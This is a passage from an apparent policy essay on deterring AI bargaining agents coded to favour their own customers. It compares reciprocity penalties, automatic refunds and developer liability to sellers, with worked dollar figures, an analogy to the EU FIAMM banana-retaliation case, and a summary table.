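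Alemanno points out that the exporters were bystanders from other industries who had gained nothing from the banana rules. *The FIAMM judgment or "going bananas"* calls the ruling a missed opportunity to spread the cost of the Community's noncompliance across society. That criticism seems right as a matter of fairness, because the Community chose to keep its rules for public policy reasons and a few manufacturers paid for that choice.

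The court's reasons do not apply well to AI agents. It wanted legislators to be free to act in the general interest without fear of being sued, and it noted that Europe's trading partners did not let their own courts enforce WTO rules either. A company that writes a partial code to attract customers has no comparable claim to that freedom. The argument that exporters accept the risk of retaliation would apply to Carla if clauses were public when she chose her agent, but it would not apply to Emma.

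The retaliation may have worked. The Community changed its banana rules in 2001, and the United States lifted the duties that July. But the change followed a settlement, so it is hard to tell how much the exporters' losses contributed. If they did contribute, the case for compensating the exporters is stronger, because everyone else benefited from a settlement that those losses helped bring about.

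### Refunds and liability

Emma could get compensation without going to court. A law or a marketplace's rules could require a developer to refund any customer who gets less than her impartial share because of its code. Omar's agent would send a receipt whenever it matched, and the developer would pay Emma $15.

If every affected customer automatically gets a refund, the developer bears the whole loss. The code then stops being profitable once 57 percent of restrained agents match, the same threshold as if users noticed every bad deal. This holds even if the company can charge its customers for everything they gain. If users notice only half their bad deals, the threshold without refunds is 73 percent, so automatic refunds would strengthen deterrence. Voluntary refunds for only the few people who protest would weaken it, because Emma would no longer have a reason to complain.

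Refunds only partly address the complaint about leverage, since an agent that penalized Emma would still be using her to put pressure on a company. The refunds would also have to cover penalties in full, and refunding Emma would not return the $5 that a penalty costs Omar.

Making developers liable to the other side would avoid using Emma at all. Suppose her agent gets $70 and its developer has to pay Omar the $30 he lost. The partial code was worth only $20 more to her than a restrained one, so the developer cannot recover the $30 by charging her for the advantage. If every seller collected compensation, the developer would lose money on the partial code even if no agent had a reciprocity clause.

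Few sellers would collect, because most would never know what they had lost. With payments of $30, the code remains profitable unless sellers recover in more than two-thirds of cases. If the law tripled the payment to $90, recovery in 22 percent of cases would be enough to make the code unprofitable. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would work for users, who suffer small losses they cannot see, and sellers are in the same position. A regulator that ran trial sales could estimate the loss across all of a company's deals and collect it at once.

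The company might pass the cost on to its customers. But $5 million spread over a million subscribers is $5 each, and it would be part of a price that people can see before they choose. Emma's employer would pay her share, and the employer is the one that can switch agents.

| Measure | Complaint it answers best | What it leaves unanswered | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and an offer of restraint | Opportunity | Emma's locked settings | Nearly eliminates it if people accept one sale at a time |
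| Judging conduct | Sorting | Desert, since the agent acts and not the person | Small loss if partiality is visible |
| Nothing harsher than matching | Leverage | The remaining $15 loss | Needs 57% of restrained agents instead of 44% |
| Appeal by the developer | Sorting, when it is mistaken | Losses before the appeal succeeds | Small loss from delay |
| Automatic refunds | Desert and opportunity | Leverage, if penalties continue | Stronger than when users miss bad deals |
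| Developer's liability to sellers | All four | Higher prices for customers | Strong if enforcement is frequent or payments are large |

Liability requires a law that defines partiality and a company subject to that law. It would work poorly against an open model that someone downloads and runs at home, since the company that released it may have no control over how it bargains. Warner's draft handles a similar case by treating a person who runs her own agent as its provider. If Carla downloaded a model and told it to be ruthless, she would be both developer and principal, so holding her liable would also hold the developer liable.
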